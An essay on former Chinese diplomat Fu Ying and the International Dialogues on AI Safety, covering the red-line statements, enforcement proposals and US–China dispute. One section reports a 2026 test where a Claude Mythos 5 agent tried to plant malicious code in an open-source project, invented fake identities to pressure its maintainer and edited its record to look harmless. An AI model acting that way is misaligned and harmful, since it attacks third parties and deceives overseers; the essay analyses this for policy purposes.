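# Fu Ying and the International Dialogues on AI Safety

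## Fu Ying and the start of the dialogues, 2019 to 2023

Fu Ying is a retired Chinese diplomat and former vice minister of foreign affairs who now works on international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing. She has signed three joint statements on the extreme risks of artificial intelligence, in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice that September and in Shanghai in July 2025. All three came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of private meetings between Chinese and Western experts that began in October 2023. Participants sign as individuals, and the statements do not bind any government or company.

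Most of the other signatories are scientists giving their judgement of a technology they study. Fu, who is not a scientist, spent some four decades working for the Chinese state, so her signature raises the question of whether the scientists' warnings reach Chinese officials and how those officials receive them. Her signature alone cannot answer that question, so it helps to know what she had done on AI before she signed anything.

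Fu began as an interpreter in the diplomatic service in the 1970s and later ran the foreign ministry's department of Asian affairs. She was ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and the United Kingdom, then vice minister until 2013. For the next five years she chaired the foreign affairs committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes her as one of the highest-ranking women in the ministry's history. In November 2018 Tsinghua opened the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a think tank with Fu as its founding chair, and she has done most of her work on AI through it.

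### Principles and a panel in Beijing, 2019

The centre took up AI within months. In July 2019 Fu moderated a session on AI governance at the World Peace Forum in Beijing, where CISS released a report on how young Chinese people see the technology's risks. That year, according to Singer and colleagues, she also led the development of a set of AI principles, including that AI should be "safe/secure and controllable" (the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security). Singer and colleagues mention the principles in one sentence, citing a translation in Jeffrey Ding's newsletter *ChinAI*, and do not say whether anyone adopted them.

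A committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology issued a second set of Chinese principles in mid-2019. Its eight principles for AI governance include fairness, respect for privacy and, as in the first set, *anquan* and controllability. Fu often cites them as government policy, and no known record shows that she wrote them.

She presented them to a foreign audience on 21 November 2019, on a panel called "Understanding the AI challenge to humanity" at the New Economy Forum in Beijing. The biographer Walter Isaacson chaired the panel, and the other speakers were former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Fu published her speaking notes a few weeks later as *Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity* (2019), and CISS posted them in Chinese and English the following spring as *傅莹在创新经济论坛上关于人工智能的发言* (2020).

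The notes begin with the view that superintelligent AI is still a long way off. In 2019 Fu worried about the relationship between China and the United States, the two countries building the technology. She argued that before discussing how to manage AI, they had to decide whether they would do it together or as enemies. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on restraint only after several crises, some of which could have ended in catastrophe, and she asked whether it would take a bigger crisis this time. She also pointed out that lawmakers usually wait for society to reach a consensus, but an AI product needs rules as soon as people start using it.

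Fu attributed part of the American fear of Chinese ambitions to a misreading of China's 2017 AI development plan. She said the plan aimed for China to become one of the world's main centres of AI innovation by 2030, but readers abroad had taken it to mean the only one. She proposed that China publish good translations alongside its major documents and correct misunderstandings quickly.

Fu recounts Kissinger's side of the exchange in a later essay, *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*. She writes that he had asked specifically to join the AI session. He replied that the basic question was whether the two countries were becoming true adversaries, and warned that if they parted ways, they would compete everywhere and divide the world.

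Fu told a sharper version in a February 2025 newspaper article, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*. In it, Kissinger voices concern about AI safety and asks for the Chinese view. Fu answers that if China and the United States work with the rest of humanity, they should be able to keep AI under control, but that if countries stay at odds and turn advanced AI on each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". She told the same story at a panel in Paris that month, according to CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*.

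That sentence is her recollection from five years later and appears in neither version of the 2019 notes. She may have said it in the discussion, which speaking notes would not capture, or on another occasion. According to the 2025 article, Kissinger and Schmidt were in town for the China Development Forum, a different event. The 2019 text does contain the question of cooperation or enmity, but not the idea of machines prevailing over people, which fits poorly with her opening remark that superintelligence was far away.

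Fu and Schmidt met again in public on 15 February 2020, at the Munich Security Conference. By then, Schmidt chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. CISS's *China And US Should Join Hands In AI Governance* (2020) names John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general and president of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, as the commentator on their exchange. Fu and Allen already knew each other from a less public setting.

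### The talks between CISS and Brookings

In October 2019 CISS and Brookings began a series of closed meetings on AI in national security. Diplomats call policy talks between people who hold no government post but can reach those who do "track two", while "track one" talks are between governments. Fu and Allen helped lead the first three rounds, each a day long, in Beijing, in Munich and then online because of the pandemic. They kept the contents confidential until December 2020, when they published a pair of essays, *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (2020).

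The subject was weapons. The two teams worked on four questions:

- which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack;
- how to keep the use of force proportionate and under human oversight;
- what data nobody should use to train such weapons, and whether states could agree not to corrupt each other's training data;
- what part the two countries should play in setting international norms.

In her essay, Fu argued against waiting for a global ban on autonomous weapons. She thought a ban would be hard to agree on and the militarisation of AI "all but inevitable", so she preferred to hold the new weapons to existing international law. She worried that an attacker might be unable to limit the range of an AI-guided strike. She also described a case in which one country contaminates another's training data, the system produces false reconnaissance, and commanders deploy forces based on it. The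 Chinese team proposed grading weapons on five levels of autonomy, from semi-automated to fully automated, so that both sides could specify what a human must do at each level.

Fu and Allen reported that the experts at the talks agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, that humans should oversee them, and that the talks should continue. Allen added that these were the experts' views and not necessarily those of their governments.

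The talks continued with money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. By April 2024, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the teams had also agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle that November. The experts' agreement came first and may have led to the presidents', but the two governments could have reached the principle on their own.

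Much of the work was on vocabulary. At the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, the teams took up the first six entries of a shared glossary, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They set the definitions published by each government's agencies side by side so that each team could see what the other meant by a word. They did not try to write common definitions.

The eleventh round met in Venice on 7 October 2024. It was separate from the IDAIS meeting held there a month earlier with the Berggruen Institute as partner. More than thirty people took part, and Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, gave a speech. CISS (2024) lists sessions on disinformation, the future of the project, and the catastrophic risks of advanced AI, including in armed conflict. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, moderated and closed for the Chinese side. CISS does not mention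 Fu, and her role in founding the series does not show that she attended every round.

Over six years the project's agenda moved from targets and proportionality towards the subject matter of IDAIS. At the thirteenth round, in Dubai in November 2025, and the fourteenth, in Munich in February 2026, the teams discussed the meaning of "loss of control", the term for when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. CISS (2026) also lists AI alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intend, among the topics in Munich.

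### The Oxford meeting

IDAIS, by contrast, began with scientists. Four of them convened the first meeting in October 2023. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Stuart Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, leads Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. The group met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

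FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, organised the event with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation. Its announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), says the purpose was to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments and prepare further cooperation to prevent the worst outcomes, including human extinction. The Safe AI Forum, founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, has since taken over the series. It accepts no money from companies that develop AI, which matters because its statements call for rules on those companies.

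At the meetings, participants first discuss technical and policy questions, then write a consensus statement based on the discussion, which they sign and publish in English and Chinese. At the later meetings, they then presented the statement to officials or other policymakers, usually within a day or so. The later meetings also dealt more explicitly with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks.

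Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) carries the Oxford statement in full. The signatories wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", and that future systems might escape human control altogether. They asked governments to:

- require registration of every model above a set level of capability, open-source copies and derivatives included;
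- monitor large data centres and keep track of AI incidents;
- subject the developers of the most advanced models to independent audits of their security and safety.

They wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion.

The statement also called for red lines, which are things an AI system must never do or be able to do, whatever the benefit. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it and all its copies down at once, and governments would cooperate to make sure that this remained possible. Developers of the most advanced models would have to convince regulators, during training and again before release, that their systems would not cross the lines. The lines were not specified until the Beijing meeting five months later.

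Nineteen people signed, but Fu did not. Four signatories worked at Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and HongJiang Zhang of the Beijing Academy of AI. All four came from research or the technology industry, though Zeng also sits on a national committee on AI governance. The Western signatories had more varied backgrounds and included a law professor and Sana Khareghani, who had run the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence. No Chinese signatory had a comparable career in government.

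### What a former official can add

CISS and Brookings bring together two national teams of security specialists who meet over years, mostly in private, and can explore an idea without anyone having to take responsibility for it. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part, defended this approach in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), saying that governments keep "total deniability" and can pick up the ideas they like. He added that serving officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion on one subject. IDAIS brings together individuals from several countries and ends with a signed public statement. The scientists' signatures give it authority but remove some of the deniability, so signing is a larger step for someone with Fu's background than joining a private dialogue.

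Someone with Fu's background can help a group of scientists in fairly ordinary ways. The Oxford text was ambitious and didn't specify which ministry or international body would carry out most of its proposals. Someone who has worked in a foreign ministry can judge which proposals an official could act on and which would be ignored. Wording also matters when a statement has to keep its meaning in two languages, as Fu had been pointing out since 2019. No public record shows who drafted which lines of any IDAIS statement, so this describes only what she was equipped to do.

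Access to policymakers also matters. Singer and colleagues describe academics as main channels for policy ideas in the Chinese system, often serving as advisers to senior leaders. They count Fu, Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan among the Tsinghua figures who were important in building China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Edelman is more cautious about what track two dialogues can achieve. He said their participants can never claim more access than governments have to each other, and have to justify the talks by the quality of their ideas.

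The same connections make Fu's statements harder to interpret than a scientist's. In her articles on AI, she explains and defends Chinese policy and puts most of the blame for failed cooperation on Washington. When she endorses a warning about AI, outsiders can't be sure whether she is expressing her own conviction or a position that Beijing is content to see aired.

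## The Beijing meeting and its red lines, March 2024

Fu first signed an IDAIS statement at the second meeting, on 10 and 11 March 2024, at the Aman Summer Palace hotel in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum, then a project of FAR.AI, hosted it with the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), a research institute. Yoshua Bengio and BAAI's founding chairman, HongJiang Zhang, co-chaired the meeting, according to *Hinton, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, and Others Sign Consensus* (2024), a short notice from Tsinghua AIR, the institute Ya-Qin Zhang leads.

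FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), describes both days of the meeting. On the first, participants presented their research on AI safety, discussed possible forms of regulation and agreed on a statement. On the second, the scientists took the statement to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI, who did not sign it. The organisers write that officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", but do not identify or quote any of them.

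A week later, in *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks*, the Financial Times took the officials' presence as a sign of "tacit official endorsement" for the forum and its outcomes. Endorsement of the forum is plausible, since such a meeting could hardly take place in Beijing against the government's wishes. The officials' presence is much weaker evidence that the government endorsed the outcomes, because an official can listen to a proposal without accepting it.

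On 7 March, three days before the meeting, foreign minister Wang Yi took a question about AI at a press conference during the annual session of China's legislature. In *Wang Yi on Global AI Governance* (2024), a summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he says that AI "should always be placed under human control" and that one should check the brakes before setting off. He also asked for AI systems that people can better interpret and predict, and for a governance body under the United Nations. He attacked the approach Americans call "small yard, high fence", which places tight controls on a small set of sensitive technologies.

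Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that follows Chinese work on AI safety, covered the remarks in its newsletter, AI Safety in China. Concordia considered the emphasis on safety a strong signal of government attention, but noted that the government's main report to the same session did not directly mention AI safety or advanced AI systems. On 24 March, Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, warned in a speech that AI might threaten humanity's common interests, but he announced no new position. Any enthusiasm among the officials who met the scientists did not show in public policy that month.

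### Fu Ying and the other Chinese signatories

The official list of signatories on the IDAIS website has 24 names. Fu's name is fifth and is the only one without a title or institution beside it. IDAIS's page on the FAR.AI site adds a 25th, Conor McGurk of the Safe AI Forum.

The organisers' announcement does not mention Fu, though it names two other governance experts, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Gillian Hadfield, then at the University of Toronto. But Tsinghua AIR lists her among the "over 30 experts" who took part, and its dean was at the meeting, so it was in a good position to know. She very probably attended, although no known photograph or account of her own confirms it. Her signature alone would not have shown this, since Bengio signed the 2025 Shanghai statement after taking part remotely (Gu, 2025, *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家*). There is no record of what Fu said in Beijing, or of whether she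 joined the session with officials on the second day, where a former vice minister might have been most useful.

Thirteen of the 24 signatories were Chinese, compared with four at Oxford. Seven were scientists:

- Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua;
- HongJiang Zhang, Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan, all from BAAI;
- Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
- Yang Yaodong, who runs an AI alignment laboratory at Peking University.

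Xue Lan was the only policy scholar among the Chinese signatories. Four others came from business: Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok; Tian Tian, chief executive of the AI company RealAI; and the investor Edward Tian. Fu was the only former diplomat among all 24 signatories.

The business signatories were an important addition. None of the Western signatories is listed as an employee of a leading AI developer, so Zhang Peng and Li Hang were the only people there from companies training their own large models. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, neither had previously expressed major concern about the risks of the most advanced AI, and the statement did not commit their companies to any concrete safety measure.

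Xue made a similar case within days, in an interview on 19 March. He argued that countries should focus on agreeing safety "bottom lines" because they had an obvious common interest in preventing loss of control, and he compared the bottom lines to the global rules on civil aviation. Fu is not known to have commented on the text that month.

### The five lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) opens with a warning of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". In 2019 Fu had begun her speaking notes by saying that superintelligence was a long way off. She could have signed the statement without changing her mind, since "within our lifetimes" could still mean decades away, but the urgency was new. The signatories also recalled that scientists and governments had worked together to avert nuclear war. Fu had given a less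 comforting account of that history in 2019, stressing that the superpowers agreed on restraint only after several crises.

The five lines, which the signatories called a "non-exhaustive" list, are these:

- On replication and improvement, no system should be able to make copies of itself or improve itself unless people give explicit "approval and assistance". This includes building new systems of similar or greater ability.
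- On power seeking, no system should take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- On weapons, no system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- On cyberattacks, no system should be able to carry out attacks autonomously that result in "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
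- On deception, no system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or how able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who attended and signed the statement, described "remarkable agreement" about the red lines, as quoted in Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024). The statement's Chinese title translates as "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus" and doesn't mention the red lines.

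World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) distinguishes between harmful uses of AI by people and harmful behaviour by the systems themselves. The weapons line is mostly about people using AI to design weapons. The other four concern what a system might do on its own, and three of these begin with the words "should be able to". A system could cross those three merely by having the capability, whereas the power-seeking line applies to actions. The signatories did not explain why they chose one form or the other, but the choice makes a large difference when someone applies the lines to a real system.

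### The plan for enforcement

The signatories wanted countries to immediately start registering AI models and training runs above "certain compute or capability thresholds" (compute is the amount of calculation used in training). A government could then see the most advanced AI within its borders and stop people from distributing or running dangerous models. The signatories gave no figure for either threshold. A draft national AI law published by Chinese legal scholars on 16 March would require developers to register "critical AI systems" with the government. These included foundation models above a "certain" scale, which the draft also did not specify.

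National regulators would then adopt common requirements to prevent developers from crossing the lines. An international audit would check each country's regulations, and only countries that passed would have access to global markets. This is the most forceful part of the plan and probably the hardest for any government to accept, as both Washington and Beijing would have to let outsiders judge their regulators. It is also in tension with Wang Yi's attack on technology barriers a few days earlier, because although a common standard differs from one country's export controls, a country that failed the audit would still be shut out.

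In other respects the plan was close to Chinese policy. Wang wanted countries to share fairly in AI's benefits, and the signatories asked for "broad access" to them. Both wanted international institutions, though Wang specified the United Nations and the signatories wrote only of "multilateral institutions and agreements". A former Chinese official could endorse most of this without contradicting her old ministry, but the market penalty was harder for her to endorse.

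As at Oxford, the signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who could meet it through "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". These methods offer very different degrees of assurance. Tests show only that a system stayed within the lines during those tests. A proof could rule out a behaviour, but it would first require a mathematical definition of "unduly". In Venice six months later, the participants again asked developers to show that their systems would not cross the Beijing lines, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

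The signatories also repeated the Oxford demand that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety. Two of them supported lower minimums when speaking for themselves. At a roundtable published on 26 March, HongJiang Zhang supported "at least 10 or 15%", in the newsletter's paraphrase. He contrasted this with the nuclear plant equipment industry, where he put safety at 95% of research and development costs. Ya-Qin Zhang had also called for a minimum below a third. The one-third figure looks more like an opening position than a number each signatory had settled on.

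### AI research and the self-improvement line

Applying the red lines makes it easier to judge whether they are clear enough to use. By late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research for the next models, while staff approve the work.

The self-improvement line applies to this kind of work because it covers building a more capable successor as well as a system changing itself. Whether a laboratory has crossed it depends first on the phrase "approval and assistance", which most naturally means that a system must need both from humans. Researchers who choose the experiments, provide the computers and check the results are clearly giving both, so their laboratory has not crossed it.

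But if the system proposes the experiments, runs them and writes the code for its successor, and a researcher signs off the whole batch at once, the approval is still explicit. The human assistance may have shrunk to keeping the machines running, and the statement does not specify whether that is enough, or whether one signature can cover a thousand changes. A laboratory could move from the first arrangement to the second over a year or two without anyone noticing when it crossed the line.

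The words "should be able to" create a further difficulty, because they refer to what a system could do if nobody had to approve anything. A laboratory might follow its approval procedures perfectly and still have a system that violates the red line. To find out, it would have to remove the approval step in a closed environment and see how far the system got.

Researchers have tried to test the part of the red line that concerns copying. Cuthbertson (2025), in *AI crosses ‘red line’ after learning to replicate itself*, reported that a team at Fudan University in Shanghai had found that an AI system could replicate itself without human assistance. Whether such a result crosses the line is debatable, because a researcher who asks a system to copy itself has arguably approved the copy.

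So a laboratory stays within the line if its staff approve the work and people also do a real part of it. On the stricter reading, which concerns what the AI system is able to do, staff approval does not determine whether the laboratory has crossed the line.

### An attack that failed

A harder case for the cyberattack red line arose in July 2026, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

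In the most serious run, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A student at the University of Texas at Dallas had spotted the malware and warned the maintainer, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

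The agent acted autonomously in any ordinary sense. AISI had set it the challenge but had not told it to attack the project or deceive anyone, nor had it told the agent not to. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its actions were real. In October it published a follow-up investigation into why the model had pursued the attack.

If the red line requires actual damage, the model did not cross it under any definition of "serious," because the attack caused no known loss.

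If the line concerns ability, the answer is less certain. One failed attempt does not prove that the model could have caused serious losses, and the damage from a successful attempt would have depended on who used the project and how quickly they noticed. But the failure depended on an alert student and a careful maintainer, so it is poor evidence that the model could not have caused such losses. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

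It also matters what counts as the "system", which the signatories did not specify. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) emphasises that the model was running without its cyber safeguards and that the testers had given it internet access. A regulator judging the product customers can buy might reach a different answer from one judging the model without safeguards. For a red line about ability, it seems better to judge the model without safeguards, since filters can fail and thieves can steal models.

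The attempt did not establish that Mythos 5 had crossed the cyberattack line, but it gives good reason to doubt that the model was safely short of it. Nor did the attempt clearly cross the other lines. The deception line covers misleading designers and regulators, whereas the agent's fake accounts were aimed at a volunteer on the internet. The power-seeking line fits better because it covers attempts as well as successes. Inventing people to get its own code approved looks like an undue way for the agent to gain influence, though the amount of influence was rather small.

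### Are the lines too vague?

A critic can object that words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" are so vague that everyone can sign and nobody can enforce. The two cases partly support this objection. A developer accused of crossing the line that uses "unduly" could always dispute the charge, because the word could cover almost anything or almost nothing. But in both cases plainer words caused most of the trouble. Defining "serious" in dollars would not settle the cyber case, and the research case depends on what it means to assist, or to be able to do something.

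The signatories wrote that researchers should develop methods to "operationalize" the lines, or make them measurable, "prior to there being a meaningful risk of them being crossed". This is a reasonable defence of a text from a two-day meeting. A month earlier, after more than four years of talks, the CISS and Brookings teams were still comparing their definitions of basic terms. If the Beijing group had insisted on precise terms, it would probably not have agreed on any lines.

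Chinese regulators already knew how to make a vague aim measurable. In February 2024 a national standards committee finalised security requirements for generative AI, which AI Safety in China described in the same issue as Wang Yi's remarks. Providers must check at least 4,000 samples of training data, of which 96% must pass, and test the model on at least 1,000 questions, where 90% of the answers must pass. The standard mainly concerns forbidden or discriminatory content, which an inspector can recognise by reading it, but reading a system's answers would not show whether it could improve itself unaided.

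Tests of dangerous abilities exist, such as AISI's simulated networks, but there is no agreement on what result in which test, with which safeguards on, means that a system has reached the line. The July incident also showed that measurement has its own dangers, since the institute had left internet access on to see what the models could do.

Some of the signatories and their allies have kept working on red lines. Zeng, Guan and colleagues re-examined the different concepts of existential risk from AI to work out what red lines should prevent. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* drew support for limits from a much wider group.

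But the signatories' answer only held for a limited time, and for cyberattacks that time has passed. The statement from the 2026 London meeting warns that people with minimal technical skill will have some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. Its signatories were still asking for "robust evaluation capacities". Accepting vague wording to reach agreement was reasonable in March 2024, when there was still time to work out the details. It is much harder to defend now that a model has attacked a real project and nobody can say for certain whether the attack crossed the red line.

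## Venice and Paris, September 2024 to February 2025

Six months after the Beijing meeting, the participants met for three days in early September 2024 at the Berggruen Institute's Casa dei Tre Oci in Venice. In their announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the organisers gave enforcement of the red lines as the focus of the meeting. Fu took part remotely, as did Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024).

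More than thirty people signed the Venice statement. FAR.AI's page on the series, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists several with experience of government, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ong Chen Hui, an official at Singapore's digital regulator. Fu therefore stood out less than she had in Beijing. Sam Bowman of Anthropic, a leading Western developer, also signed. Robinson arrived on the second day, after the scientists had settled the main points, so Fu's signature, like any other, does not show that she helped draft the statement.

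### Safety as a public good

The signatories described AI safety as a "global public good" because the risks are global (IDAIS, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, 2024). Economists use the term for something that benefits everyone, including those who do not pay for it, such as the eradication of a disease. Such goods tend to be underfunded unless governments coordinate, because each country is tempted to leave the cost to others.

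The phrase had already appeared in the Oxford statement, in the version published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Singer and colleagues also mention a paper on the same idea that several Chinese institutions released in July 2024, with Xue Lan as lead drafter. The Venice signatories added a request that states treat AI safety as an area of cooperation "distinct from broader geostrategic competition" over AI capabilities. They assumed that two countries could race to build the technology and still cooperate on its safety. Five months later in Paris, Fu was much less hopeful that this was possible.

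### Three ways to enforce a red line

The statement's first proposal is for emergency preparedness agreements. Each country would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents, and an international body would bring these authorities together. The body would ensure that every country adopted a minimum set of measures: model registration, disclosure of information about models, and "tripwires", meaning agreed signals that trigger a response. The authorities would also report incidents and draw up a joint contingency plan, so that if a model in one country crossed a red line, the others would find out and know how to respond.

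The signatories softened the market penalty from Beijing. They now mentioned limits on market access only as one example of a penalty that countries might come to use over time, wording that a former Chinese official would have found easier to sign. Their long-term aim was much the same as in Beijing, to create international arrangements strong enough to stop anyone from developing the most dangerous systems.

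The second proposal, a safety assurance framework, applies the red lines to developers. It depends on early warning thresholds, which are measured levels of ability at which a model may be close to crossing a line. The signatories gave no examples, but a threshold for the line on self-copying might be that a model completes most of the steps of copying itself to another computer during a test. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. If a model exceeded it, the developer would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative analysis that would convince scientists that the design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the case before the developer trains the model further or releases it, and outside auditors would have access to the developer's staff, systems and records.

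After release, developers would have to monitor the model's behavior, and automatic checks would shut it down if someone ran it under conditions the safety case had not covered.

Thresholds avoid part of the problem with the Beijing wording. A regulator who cannot tell whether a model has gained influence "unduly" may still be able to tell that it has reached a certain score, and can step in before the argument about the line itself begins. But the signatories left the choice of test and score to future work. They considered testing too coarse to guarantee the safety of advanced systems and wrote that the means to control such systems did not exist, so it is hard to see what a developer could put in a convincing safety case.

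The third proposal is for research on verification. An agreement on red lines is worth little if either side can break it in secret. The signatories wanted methods that would let a state check a developer's test results, and perhaps one day another state's declarations of its large training runs, without exposing confidential information. They mentioned independent audits, software that records what a system has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips.

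They proposed to pay for this through international funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research and development. The copy of the statement in Noema, the Berggruen Institute's magazine, gives the figure as one third, the same share that the signatories had demanded for safety at Oxford and in Beijing. Noema may have printed an earlier draft, which would mean that the figure was removed late.

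The signatories also asked states to adequately fund their AI safety institutes. These government-backed bodies study or test advanced AI, and China did not have one when Fu signed.

### Fu's three levels of risk

On 10 February 2025, Fu spoke in Paris at a forum run by the Tony Blair Institute, one of the events around that month's AI Action Summit. Yoshua Bengio was on the same panel, along with Alondra Nelson, who had advised President Biden on AI. Fu's article in the South China Morning Post, the one with the Kissinger story, came out of this discussion.

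Fu divided Chinese concerns about AI safety into levels. The first was the risk from present uses. AI was spreading quickly through finance, healthcare, city management and scientific research, and bringing problems with it. Fu wrote that the government had responded with rules that drew on its experience of regulating the internet and tried to balance innovation against risk, and that a number of companies now specialised in AI safety.

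The second level is the risk from future systems. She spoke more about Chinese diplomacy than about the danger. She cited the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, China's signature on the Bletchley summit declaration, and a resolution on AI capacity building that China had steered through the United Nations. She added that Chinese scientists and their foreign peers broadly agreed about safety, but she did not mention IDAIS or the red lines she had signed.

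In the newspaper version of this passage, China pays close attention to discussions of the risks of "generative AI", the kind that produces text and images. CISS's English summary has "AGI risks" instead, and its Chinese version, *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), spells out "artificial general intelligence". An editor probably misread the abbreviation, so newspaper readers saw a weaker statement about extreme risk than the one she seems to have made.

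Her third level is geopolitical interference. She asked readers to picture two curves, a steeply rising one for technical innovation and a falling one for relations between China and the United States. American companies led in developing the most advanced models, while China led in putting AI to use in the physical economy. She thought combining these strengths would be the best route to safe and responsible AI, but few people expected it to happen. Zhao quoted her in *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together* as saying that many were "not optimistic" about cooperation.

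Geopolitical rivalry makes governments less likely to share what they know about AI malfunctions and more likely to use AI against each other. It differs from the other two risks because it does not itself cause models to malfunction. This part of her case is strong, and the Venice signatories had similar worries. She went further by blaming the United States, writing that "consistent US efforts to block China's technological progress" had damaged the atmosphere for cooperation. The Chinese version is blunter and refers to an American technology "blockade" and "suppression".

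### The American reasons

US officials describe the same restrictions as self-defence. The day after Fu's panel, Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the United States would protect its AI and chips from "theft and misuse". He also promised to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people", according to Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI*. VOA (2025) reported that he accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it to strengthen military intelligence and surveillance. CBS News noted that Vance did not name China, whose vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, was attending the summit.

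Fu's article does not answer this. If Washington is right that advanced chips would strengthen the Chinese military, it has a reason to withhold them even if it does not want China to stay poor or backward. She also did not mention anything Beijing had done to damage trust.

Still, the restrictions do hinder safety work. By June 2025 the United States had put BAAI, the research institute that co-hosted the Beijing dialogue, on its Entity List of organisations subject to export controls. Singer and colleagues expected this to make contact with Chinese safety researchers harder. But "poisoning" is too strong a word for the restrictions' effect up to that point. IDAIS and the talks between CISS and Brookings continued while the chip controls were in force, and the two presidents reached their agreement on nuclear weapons in the same period.

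### The argument with Bengio over open models

Fu and Bengio disagreed about open-source AI models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Most big American companies kept their best models closed. Chinese companies mostly favoured openness, and DeepSeek had just startled the industry with a cheap and powerful open model.

Fu argued that openness lets more people find a system's weaknesses and fix them sooner. Openness also fitted what she called the Chinese belief in developing AI to benefit people. She granted that it carried risks, but found the secrecy of some large companies more worrying. Bengio objected that criminals can download an open model too, but he conceded that, "from a safety point of view", it was easier to spot problems in DeepSeek's model than in ChatGPT.

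So each accepted the other's main fact, but they disagreed about how much it mattered. Bengio's argument is stronger for the most dangerous models. Inspection helps only if someone can act on the findings, and a developer who finds a serious flaw in a published model cannot recall the copies. For weaker models, Fu's argument holds up well, since misuse does limited harm and outside scrutiny takes few resources. Her view also matched her government's. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* had called for AI technologies to be available to the public "under open-source terms".

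The BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* reported "heated exchanges" and opened with Fu making fun of the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio had led. She thanked him for a "very, very long" document and said that the Chinese translation ran to about 400 pages and she had not finished it. The *AI Action Summit report* by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, says she suggested "TL:DR", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read".

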